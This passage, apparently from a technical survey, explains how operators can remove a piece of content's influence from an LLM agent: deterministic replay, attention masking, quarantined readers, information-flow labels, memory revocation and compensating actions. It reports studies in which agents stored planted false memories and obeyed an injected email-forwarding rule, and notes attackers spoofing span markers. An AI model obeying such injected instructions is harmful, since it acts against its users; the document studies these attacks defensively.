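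The number of recomputed tokens followed the predicted line. When the researchers moved the target from the first turn of the LongMemEval episodes to the last, the number of tokens replay recomputed fell from 1,218 to 162, while a restart always recomputed 1,330. Replay also matched the reference on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where a restart recomputed 2.9 to 4.3 times as many tokens as replay.

The comparison between 133 and 1,235 tokens overstates how much replay would usually save. Most of the saving comes from prefix caching, which servers already do and which reduces a restart to 202 tokens. The rest depends on an oracle that marks which of the agent's later turns did not depend on the target. In these sessions, half of the twelve turns after the target were independent of it, so the software could process their old text as input instead of generating it again. Yao and colleagues acknowledge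 that this oracle is stronger than anything the taint lemma assumes. When no turn was independent, replay took exactly as many tokens as a restart with prefix caching. An operator without such an oracle has to treat every turn after the target as dependent, so replay would save no tokens over that restart.

The oracle accounts for even more of the saving in time. When every later turn was independent, replay took 2.9 to 3.7 seconds and a restart took 11.5 to 12.7, but prefix caching alone made the restart only about 1% faster. Caching saves little time because re-reading about a thousand tokens takes 0.1 to 0.15 seconds on the researchers' RTX 4090 graphics card, far less than generating text. If the oracle wrongly marked a turn as independent, the agent would keep a turn that the target had influenced, and the result would no longer be exact.

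These sessions are also very short. Fan and colleagues examined 665,186 requests from coding agents and found a median input of about 132,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times the length of a whole restart in the table. Keeping a clean prefix saves far more computation at that length. But if the target arrived early, the operator may have to replay hundreds of steps, and no published test has checked whether the states would still match after a replay that long.

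### When the same calculation gives different numbers

The first assumption, that the model's output is deterministic, fails on most servers even when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

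Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the result of one user's request can depend on how many other people are using the server. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up their sums differently depending on the size of that batch. Given exactly the same set of requests, a server's forward pass produces exactly the same bits every time, so the common explanation for varying results, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

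In the main demonstration, Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Small differences like this grow quickly because each new token depends on those before it. Gond and colleagues found that answers produced under varying load often matched a reference for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any tokens matched after the first difference.

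For an agent, a difference in recomputation matters if it changes the action. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two of 188 requests led to a different function call when only the other requests in the batch changed. If every call independently had that chance of changing, a replay of seven turns with one call each would include at least one changed call about 7% of the time, and a replay of a hundred turns about 66% of the time.

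Another problem is that replay reads text that the twin would have written, and the kernels for reading many tokens at once usually add numbers in a different order from those for generating one at a time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a training program recomputed text that a model had generated, between 1.0% and 47.7% of the tokens matched bit for bit. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three small, older models with and without a KV cache. The texts diverged in every case at 16-bit precision, but no token changed at 32-bit precision.

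These differences break the equality, but they don't bring the target back. One can treat the server's state as another input, $w_t$, so that $R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t, w_t)$. The restored state contains nothing from the target, and the other users' requests are unrelated to the traveller's health. If the load during the replay is typical and the replayed agent generates its own text again, it reaches each possible state with the same probability as the twin would. However, the operator loses the simplest test of the software, because a single different token no longer reveals a fault when rounding could have caused it.

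### The price of identical bits

Thinking Machines Lab's proposed remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the default kernels took 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

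Later versions slow inference less. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% in the serving program SGLang. The method also covers random sampling by deriving each request's noise from a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token. But the slowdown can affect everyone who shares the server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415.

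Gond and colleagues avoid this by generating text with the fast kernels and then checking it in blocks of fixed shape. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests never had to go back. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the fast kernels, but processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to the same size. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels, but it works poorly when few requests are active.

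The most recent systems have nearly eliminated the slowdown in some settings. Xin and colleagues keep fixed only the kernel choices that depend on the batch. Their method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes that servers offer. Qi and colleagues keep fixed the shape of the calculation that includes a protected request, which added 0.5% to 0.8% to the running time of ordinary batching in PyTorch.

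Being independent of the batch is still not enough for replay, which also needs a cropped cache and re-read text to give the same bits as the original computation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this directly. They had a model generate a response, gave the same text to a separate copy to read, and compared the scores for the next token at each position. The table counts identical sets of scores, using the FlashAttention 3 kernels for all but Vosti:

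| Serving program | Llama-3.1-8B, batch varied | Llama-3.1-8B, written then re-read | Gemma-3-4B, batch varied | Gemma-3-4B, written then re-read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

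The deterministic modes worked perfectly on one model and failed on the other, so an operator has to test the particular model and kernels in use. Vosti has a computer-checked proof. The proof's central condition is that every reusable cache entry equals, bit for bit, the value the model would compute by reading the same text without a cache. Cropping requires exactly this condition. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti is slower than the default modes of both other programs.

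All these guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers, and Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version and number format from their guarantee. If the provider has updated its servers by the time the personnel office calls three weeks later, the agent can still replay turns 4 to 10, but its state may no longer match bit for bit what the twin would have computed on the old servers. Rebuilding the whole state from the log and comparing it also requires the deterministic mode to have been on since turn 1. The operator therefore has to accept its overhead in every session, before knowing which ones will need a repair.

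## Keeping content separate before it is read

Replay has to repeat every turn after the target because any of them may have drawn on it. An operator can avoid most of that work by deciding in advance what a text may influence. The strictest option is to let the model process a passage but prevent anything outside the passage from attending to it.

### Blocking attention to a marked passage

Russinovich does this with a span veto. Before prefill, the software marks a passage (the span) and adds a condition to the attention mask, which already stops tokens from attending to later ones. The new condition stops tokens outside the span from attending to tokens inside it, in every layer and head. Tokens inside the span can still attend to each other and to earlier text.

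In the earlier two-layer example, the veto prevents the word "hotels" from giving the medical sentence any weight, so the new token receives 0, as it would in the twin.

The guarantee is a form of noninterference. Replacing the span's content with any other text that starts at the same position and has the same number of tokens leaves every vector outside the span bit-for-bit identical. This holds if no channel carries information from the span to a token outside it in any layer, and if the software computes deterministically, regardless of what else is in the batch.

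The proof is an induction over layers. Let $S$ be the set of positions in the span. For a token $i$ outside it, the veto removes the span from the inputs of each layer:

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(\{x_j^{(\ell)} : j \le i,\ j \notin S\}\big)$$

Each vector entering the first layer depends only on its own token, so the vectors outside the span are the same whatever the span contains. If all the outside vectors are the same entering layer $\ell$, they are also the same entering layer $\ell+1$, because $F_\ell$ receives nothing else. The positions also match because the span's place and length are fixed.

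The same reasoning applies to text the agent writes later. Each new token's probabilities come from vectors outside the span, so with the same random numbers the agent writes the same words and makes the same tool calls whatever the span contains. The span's contents therefore don't affect the agent's summaries and plans either, which no edit to the cache could ensure.

The length condition matters because a long diagnosis takes more tokens than a short one. Russinovich suggests padding spans to fixed lengths where the length is sensitive. The theorem also covers only replacing the content with other content of the same length, not removing it. If the sentence had never been in the agent's profile, the text after it would be at earlier positions and so have slightly different vectors. The agent under the veto therefore matches its twin exactly only if we define the twin as an agent that received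 filler of the same length under the same veto.

Recurrent layers have no attention mask, so the software runs them twice. The second pass computes their running state as if the span's inputs were absent, and tokens outside the span receive that state.

Russinovich checked the veto on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters and seven kinds of layer design. All ten passed four tests:

- Substituting the span's content changed no bit of any outside vector.
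- The attention weight from outside the span into it was exactly zero.
- Documents without a marked span gave the same bits as before.
- The models could recover eight facts stated only inside a span 8 times out of 8 without the veto and 0 times out of 8 with it, when they answered "unknown".

The eight questions are weak evidence on their own, since a model that leaked a third of the time could miss all eight by luck. The bit comparison is much stronger evidence because a single differing bit reveals a fault. It also revealed a problem in the largest model, gpt-oss-120B, which normally sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The outside vectors matched exactly only when the software ran all the sub-networks for every token.

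The veto has to be in place before the model processes the text that follows. If the personnel office calls after turn 10 and the operator masks the medical sentence then, this has the same effect as deleting the sentence's cache entries, and later entries still depend on it. For the same reason, a server that shares one cache among users with different permissions voids the guarantee for all of them. The operator could replay from turn 3 with the sentence masked, but this is better than deleting the sentence only if people still need to see it in the profile.

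An attacker can also put a span's closing marker in a web page, so that the rest of the page falls outside the veto. Randomly chosen markers prevent this, but nothing stops unmarked text from revealing the same fact as marked text, such as a line elsewhere in the profile about a weekly appointment at a clinic.

The larger drawback is that the agent cannot use masked content at all. That is fine for a diagnosis that should never have been included, but an agent booking travel cannot choose a hotel if every hotel description is masked.

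### A reader that returns one of a few answers

A separate instance of the model can read the content and return only a limited answer. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison described a version of this design in which one model chooses actions without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The acting model receives only the name of a variable that holds the quarantined model's output. It can pass this variable to a tool, for example to email a summary to the user, but it cannot base a decision on the contents.

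Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the reader return numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The reader turns each product review into two integers for their shopping agent, which never sees the review itself. One of the integers scores the review's support for the product from 0 to 10. An instruction hidden in a review can produce a false score, but it cannot reach the shopping agent as an instruction.

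This is enough to stop injected commands, but an integer of unlimited size could encode an entire medical file. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts only bounded integers, fixed lists and similar types, and rejects free text. The agent creates a branch that starts as a copy of its context, reads the content and returns a value in a form the agent fixed beforehand. The software then discards the branch, and only the returned value enters the original agent's cache.

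If the reader must choose one of $k$ answers, then for content $Z$ and answer $A$

$$I(Z;A) \le H(A) \le \log_2 k$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy, both in bits. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, use this bound in a design for tracking how much private information leaves an agent. It holds however much the reader has read, provided that the list of answers does not itself depend on the content. If the reader may write its own options, it can hide the diagnosis in their wording. A refusal or an error counts as one more answer, and the time the reader takes to respond could carry extra information that the bound doesn't count.

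Suppose the travel agent never opens the traveller's profile but sends a reader three questions about it:

| Question | Permitted answers | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four districts suits the traveller? | 4 | 2 |
| Does the traveller need a ground-floor room? | 2 | 1 |
| How much time should the transfer allow? | 8 | 3 |

The profile has 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 possible combinations, or six bits, so with all other inputs and the random numbers fixed, it can put the agent into at most 64 different states. Suppose the traveller has one of 1,000 equally likely conditions. Someone who sees everything the agent does can name one condition for each combination, so they will guess correctly at most 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. Four more yes-or-no questions would bring the total to ten bits, which could be enough to identify the condition.

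The operator therefore has to count the bits revealed by all the answers about a document combined. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) recommends keeping this count for each document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which lets an agent ask yes-or-no questions about hidden data, limits the number of calls because unlimited questions would eventually reveal everything. Bits can also leak unnoticed, without an explicit question. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes such a leak in CaMeL, a well-known system that separates a planning model from a reading model. A security check can stop a run or let it continue depending on a secret, which reveals one bit. CaMeL's software retries after a failure without tracking information through the retry loop, so an attacker can repeat the process until the whole secret is revealed.

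A few bits can still have a large effect. The answer to "Should the hotel be near a hospital?" carries at most one bit, but it can make the agent book a different hotel from its twin. The bound only limits how much others can learn from the agent's behaviour.

### Checking whether the answer would have changed

Limited answers also make exact removal less work. Suppose that after turn 10, the personnel office asks for the medical sentence to be removed. The software can give a new reader the profile without that sentence, along with the same three questions. If the answers are the same, the travel agent has received exactly what its twin would have, and its state needs no repair. If an answer differs, the software starts the replay from that answer.

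This works only if the sentence reached the agent solely through the reader, and the agent's questions depended on the sentence only through earlier answers. With fixed random numbers, the result is exactly the twin's state. If the new reader draws fresh random numbers, each possible final state is still as likely as it is for the twin, because the software decides whether to replay by comparing the readers' answers. Deciding based on the booking would bias the result.

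The check saves work when the answers usually stay the same. Jacob et al. and Kravchenko et al. tested their readers against attacks, so their experiments do not measure how often the answers would stay the same.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) designed a system around the same idea in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*. Instead of training a model for a task, a company can put $k$ worked examples, chosen from a collection of $n$, at the start of every prompt. If someone withdraws one of the $n$ examples, the company only has to produce the prompt it would have built from the remaining $n-1$, because the model's weights never depended on the examples.

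This is easy when the examples are chosen at random. If the company draws four examples from 10,000, only one withdrawal in 2,500 affects the prompt, and the company then draws a replacement. On some tasks, however, models do better with a varied set of examples. An existing method represents each example as a vector, sorts the vectors into $k$ clusters and picks the example nearest the centre of each cluster. Every example then influences the choice, even if it never appears in the prompt, because removing it shifts a centre. To remove an example exactly, the company would have to repeat the clustering, which takes longer for larger collections.

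Muresanu and colleagues round the centres to a grid with a random offset. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Removing one shifts their average by at most about 0.001. If the grid lines are 0.05 apart, the rounded centre changes at most about 2% of the time. In general, for grid spacing $g$, the chance that a removal changes the clusters is of order $1/(gn)$. Repeating the clustering takes work proportional to $n$, so the expected work per removal is proportional to

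$$\frac{1}{gn} \times n = \frac{1}{g}$$

which no longer depends on the size of the collection. The software checks whether the clusters would change and usually finds that it has nothing to do. If the withdrawn example was itself in the prompt, the next nearest one takes its place.

In tests with LLaMA, rounding did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The method beat the original clustering on three of the four tasks in the comparison. However, it makes the prompt longer for every query. On one task, the method with two examples in the prompt took less computation than fine-tuning a model and retraining it after each withdrawal, as long as there were fewer than about 5,200 queries per withdrawal. On another task, with much longer inputs, the limit was about 440.

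The calculation assumes that withdrawals are spread randomly over the collection. Someone who chose withdrawals to cause as many changes as possible could force far more work. The guarantee also covers only the choice of examples for new prompts. An agent that started under the old prompt has written text and filled its cache after reading the withdrawn example, so it still needs a replay. The server must also discard any stored cache of the old prompt.

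### Labels that restrict what comes next

If the agent has to read the content itself, information-flow labels can at least limit what it does afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. When data are combined, the stricter label wins. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan another, only Ben and Carol may read a text based on both. The label of the agent's context combines the labels of everything in it:

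$$\ell_{\text{context}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

where $\sqcup$ stands for this combination. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. If only the traveller, the travel desk and the personnel office may read the profile, the software will refuse to send the itinerary to the manager at turn 10, even though the itinerary never mentions the condition.

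A label can only become stricter as the agent reads more. The software cannot determine which parts of the context the model used for a given output, so it has to assume the model used all of them. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a label blocks an action, no further reading can unblock it. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in random order and four of them return restricted data. On average, the first restricted result arrives at about the fourth call, so about 84% of the calls either return restricted data or run under the stricter label.

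Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far better system design can reduce this share. They used a simulator instead of live models and spread tasks of 20 tool calls over several agents. An agent that handles restricted data, even just to pass it on, keeps the restricted label. The best arrangement let agents send results directly to the agents that needed them. Compared with this, with five agents and four restricted calls, passing everything through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the share of restricted calls, and connecting the agents in a ring added about 3.

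Using more agents also helped, since each has its own context, but the number of direct connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the restricted tools to a few specialised agents also reduced the share. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls restricted, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. Attribution is one candidate. *Sightline* (2026) used it to remove half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes.

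Tests with live agents show what the restrictions cost. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents based on GPT-4o, by now an old model, completed when nobody attacked them:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
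| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES does better than the ordinary agent under the same policy in three of the four areas because it stores restricted results in variables and processes them with an isolated reader, so the context's label rises less often. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that once the agent opens one untrusted variable without the user's approval, hiding the others no longer gives it more freedom to act. In *SPA*, which keeps labels on stored results across requests, enforcement cut the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

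Disposable branches recover much of the loss. Kravchenko and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Luna agent completed 88% of a set of long office tasks with branches and 56.5% without them, and no attack succeeded in either case. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an isolated sub-agent may read untrusted data and return a labelled result without raising the calling agent's label.

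Labels can also show that an agent needs no repair. If the software tracks every flow and the context never acquired the profile's label, nothing in the profile can have influenced the agent. FIDES does not quite support this conclusion because it tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent emails the manager only when the profile mentions an illness, the absence of an email reveals that the profile mentions none. The designers of FIDES judged that blocking such flows would forbid too many ordinary tool calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* covers them with a computer-checked proof that noninterference holds for every agent program written in its small language, except that a secret may still affect whether a program finishes.

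Once the agent has read restricted content, however, a label does not remove that content's influence from the agent's state. At turn 7 the travel agent sends the hotel only a name and some dates, which a reasonable policy allows, but the medical sentence can still affect which hotel the agent picks. If a manager approves an exception to the policy, the agent is allowed to do more, but its cached vectors and its preference for the hospital district stay the same.

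To get an agent with the old label and a matching state, the operator has to go back to a context that never contained the sentence. The operator can either replay from a checkpoint, using the labels to choose which one, or return to the agent that created the branch. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that discarding a branch leaves the original agent's label unchanged. Their proof does not cover the outside world, where a hotel booking made by the branch would remain after the software discarded the branch.

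## Influence that has left the model's state

Changing the travel agent's state does not cancel the hotel reservation. By the time the personnel office calls, the medical sentence may also have affected a memory file that other sessions read, an itinerary in the manager's inbox and the traveller's replies. Software can undo some of these effects but can only compensate for or record others.

### Stored memories

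Suppose the agent saved its notes after turn 6, and another session reads them a month later to book the traveller's next trip. Rewinding the first session to turn 3 removes the notes only if the snapshot includes the memory file, which is easy to overlook. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) cites an issue report for Google's agent toolkit titled "Rewound turns still stored in long-term memory".

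Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether memory systems delete a fact when the user asks them to. Their benchmark, Bemula, contains 135 requests to forget something, spread across 50 multi-session dialogues. Because a system that never stored the fact would seem to have forgotten it, each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the request and the agent's confirmation. A system gets credit for forgetting only if it can still state the fact after the control version.

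The control is not the twin, which would have received neither the fact nor the request. Bemula therefore measures whether the fact is gone, not whether the agent behaves as if it had never known it. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Memory system and model | Fact stored | Forgotten, asked directly | Withheld under attack | Other facts kept | Requests fully met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
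| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 80.0 | 0 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 1.5 |
| Whole transcript in context, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 0.7 |

The best system passed only 1.5% of requests, or two out of 135. The measure is strict: to pass a request, a system has to answer about a dozen questions correctly, plus three about facts it should have kept. A system with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 15 questions right would pass only 21% of requests. But no system came near 90% on the forgetting questions.

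In most of the systems, the request never changed what was already stored. A plain retrieval system saved the request as another message, and SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. LangMem did delete stored facts, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also deleted some that no request had mentioned, such as the user's street address. When users asked to replace an old value with a new one, the two stronger models usually answered with the new one, but the old value remained in the store and attacks could still extract it.

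Some systems keep outdated facts on purpose and mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined five of these systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* and found that none enforced the mark by default. Their searches returned the revoked fact, ranked it above its replacement, and led agents to act on it.

Copies can also survive in storage that the agent doesn't search. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for memories on those topics and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

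### How long a stored memory stays active

Studies of planted memories give the clearest evidence that a memory can influence an assistant after its source is gone. In *Hidden in Memory* by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), assistants read an outside document and stored a false statement about their user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers then opened a new conversation without the document. When a separate program managed the memory, the assistants showed the behaviour the attacker wanted in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational tests. These rates cover both storing the statement and acting on it.

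Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, isolated the role of memory by deleting the conversation history between sessions, so only the memory database carried over. Agents stored a false rule about forwarding email in the first session. In the fourth session, they recalled it in all 2,520 runs and, without any defence, obeyed it 88.6% of the time. The nine open models had all obeyed such rules in an earlier screening, so the rate for models in general is probably lower.

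Two Claude models did not obey the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never stored it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored a warning about it. The warning is much safer than the rule, but the twin's memory would contain neither.

Leong also removed the tool that recalls memories. Eight of the nine models then never followed the rule. The ninth had refused to act on its memory of the rule, but without the tool it reread the rule in the original document, which was still in the document store, and followed it in all 40 runs. A repair therefore has to cover the source as well as the memories made from it.

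### Revoking everything derived from a bad source

If the software records what each memory came from, an operator can repair the memory store without wiping it. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes how to do this once someone has identified the bad source. The software follows the records forward and revokes every stored memory derived from that source. It then replays only the steps that wrote those memories, with the bad input removed. If it cannot clean a step's input, it returns to a checkpoint and repeats every step after that point.

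In one test, an agent read a travel file that contained an instruction to consult a restricted document about reimbursements. The agent saved that instruction and a harmless fact about a contractor's meal allowance. The software revoked four memories and replayed two writes. The agent went back to using the public policy and retained the fact about the allowance.

On simulated tasks with separate memory entries, this procedure kept as much useful memory as a full rollback and took 9 model calls after the attack was detected, compared with 17 for the rollback. Doing nothing took 8 calls, evidently for the follow-up tasks, so the repair itself took about one call instead of nine. When memory was a single rolling summary, the procedure saved no calls because the software always had to fall back on the checkpoint.

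Recording where each entry came from helps even when nobody knows which entries are bad. In a test reported in *memorywire* (2026), deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64 out of 1, the best of seven ways to clean a poisoned store. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to repeat even fewer steps. It keeps an affected step if at least one source that isn't faulty also supports it, and replays only the steps the final answer needs. In 150 cases with known faulty memories, it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time. But when the researchers asked the last question again using the repaired store, 26.6% of the corrected answers were wrong again. Replaying nearly every step reduced this to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

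The rule about independent support tests whether other sources justify a choice, but removal depends on whether the removed content caused it. Good reviews may justify the hotel near the hospital even if the medical sentence led the agent to choose it. The rule is also lenient, because a plan that sets a destination and a budget survives if it cites one sound source, even if that source supports only the destination.

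*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, and returns an item to use only after rebuilding and checking it. With complete records, nothing affected stays in use during the repair, whereas six ordinary memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available. After deletions, however, attempting every possible repair restored only 24.6% of the candidates on one benchmark and 5.5% on another. The other candidates often could not be restored because rebuilding them required the deleted source.

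How much an operator loses depends on what the records count as a source. Ameur and colleagues count everything the model had in its context when it wrote a memory. If a memory has $f$ original messages behind it and users withdraw a random share $p$ of all messages, it survives with probability

$$(1-p)^f$$

Withdrawing 1% of messages leaves 96% of memories intact when $f$ is 4, but only 37% when $f$ is 100. In the experiments, a model that summarised whole sessions after reading its earlier summaries lost 73.0% of its memories when 1% of messages were withdrawn. One that took notes on four messages at a time lost 3.8%, and answered questions better even before any withdrawal. In both cases, rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored answer quality to its original level.

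The Linera system enforces deletion with encryption. It computes each memory's key from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source key makes every memory derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. Linera's developers planted 71 secrets, deleted them, and searched for them with access to every file and all current keys. They recovered 70 after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. When the records named only the three most similar passages as each memory's sources, they still recovered the topics of 13 secrets.

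An operator can undo the target's influence on long-term memory if the software has recorded every source from the beginning. The encryption has no effect on text that has already left the system.

### Actions in the outside world

Restoring a snapshot undoes an action completely if the action changed only things that the software controls, such as files in a test environment, and the snapshot covers all of them. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) points out that restoring a conversation does not restore the state of the operating system and may not restore the cached vectors the model attends to.

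For everything else, it is best to intervene before the action takes effect. In *Cordon* (2026), an agent's local changes take effect at once but remain reversible, while emails, payments and other outside effects wait until the software has checked the whole task. *MemTX* (2026) also holds back irreversible calls. For example, an agent can't issue a refund while its belief that the customer is entitled to one is still provisional.

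Delaying an action helps only if the objection arrives before the delay ends. The personnel office called after turn 10, so a check at turn 7 would have found nothing wrong with the booking. The mistake might have been caught by waiting a day, but the room might have been taken by then.

After release, the remaining option is a compensating action, a second action that offsets the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that breaks a long transaction into small ones and gives each an operation to reverse it. For the travel agent, the options look like this:

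| Action | Before release | After release | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Discard the request | Cancel | The hotel's record, perhaps a fee |
| Payment | Discard the request | Refund | Two entries on a statement |
| Published file | Discard the draft | Take it down | Any copies and access logs |
| Itinerary sent to the manager | Delete the draft | Send a correction | What the manager has read |

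The twin would have made no booking to cancel, so compensation adds an event to the history instead of removing one. The new event can also draw attention. A manager who receives a correction naming a different hotel may wonder what was wrong with the first, and an honest explanation would reveal what the deleted sentence was about.

A cancellation may also be possible but harmful. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a rollback that the software can carry out from one that still makes sense given what has been agreed since. If the traveller's colleagues have booked rooms in the same hotel, cancelling the traveller's room leaves the colleagues in the wrong part of town.

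Proofs about replay usually exclude effects on outside systems. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that a proof for Durable Functions, a system that recovers interrupted programs by replaying them, excludes external calls because repeating them can produce visible duplicates. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for each task, pass it on to any service they call, and undo everything done under that identifier on request. This would make many bookings reversible, but most existing services were not built to do this.

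### The traveller's reply

Suppose the traveller answers the hotel suggestion after turn 7: "That one's fine. Find me somewhere quiet for dinner nearby, and I have to be home by Thursday." The operator later removes the medical sentence and replays the session, and the agent suggests the hotel by the station instead. If the traveller had read that suggestion, they would have written a different reply.

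Keeping the reply produces the state that Yao and colleagues define as exact, because their twin receives the logged inputs. But the agent now takes "That one's fine" to mean that the traveller approves of the hotel near the station, a hotel the traveller has never seen, and may pay for it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls such messages referential because they build on something the assistant wrote. A reply can also reintroduce the target. If the traveller had written that being near a hospital was a relief, the agent would learn from the reply much of what the operator had removed.

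Dropping the reply cuts that path but also loses the Thursday deadline, which probably had nothing to do with the hotel. The operator could keep only the sentence about Thursday, but someone would then have to judge which of the traveller's words depended on the suggestion. Uyar doesn't drop anything a user has said. Wang and colleagues don't either, but they don't accept a user's message as independent evidence for a claim or plan.

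The proof by Ameur and colleagues has a gap at the same point. It shows that forgetting a source and everything written with that source in view leaves the remaining memories independent of it, but it assumes that the sources are independent of one another. Their system treats a user's message as a new source, but the traveller's reply depends on the hotel the agent suggested, which in turn depended on the medical sentence.

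Asking the traveller again gets a real answer to the new suggestion and comes closest to what would have happened without the sentence. But it takes some of the traveller's time and is pointless once the trip is over. Software also cannot erase the traveller's memory of the first suggestion, so they may ask what happened to the hotel near the hospital.

The operator doesn't always have to choose. If everything the traveller saw before replying is identical in the replay, the old reply still answers the right question and can stay. Rerunning the agent until this happens would be a mistake, because it would select for the hotel near the hospital. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes a related practice in preparing training data. The software regenerates the assistant's turns in recorded conversations and rejects any that disagree with the originals, because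 the user's later messages build on the originals. After a rejection, it keeps the original turn or discards the conversation, depending on the type of conversation. This produces coherent dialogues, but if used for removal, it would preserve the choices that the target had influenced.

When the texts differ, asking again is the only safe option for an approval, because a mistaken approval can cost money. For a plain fact such as the deadline, keeping the reply is usually better, even though the traveller might have phrased it differently or left it out.

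Another company's agent can in principle return to a checkpoint, but only if its operator agrees and has kept the necessary records. Otherwise, the travel agent's operator can only record which messages its agent sent and to whom.

### Transcripts that become training data

If the provider later trains a model on the travel agent's transcript, the target's influence moves into the weights, and replaying seven turns cannot remove it. Removing it exactly requires retraining the model without the transcript, which Lin, Xu and colleagues call prohibitively costly in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026). Further training can suppress the fact only approximately, and they add that the agent may still find the fact in its memory or get it back through a tool afterwards.

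Deleting the medical sentence from the transcript before training would not be enough either, because the model would still be trained to imitate the summary and the choice of hotel. The provider would have to train on the replayed session instead, or leave the session out of the training data.

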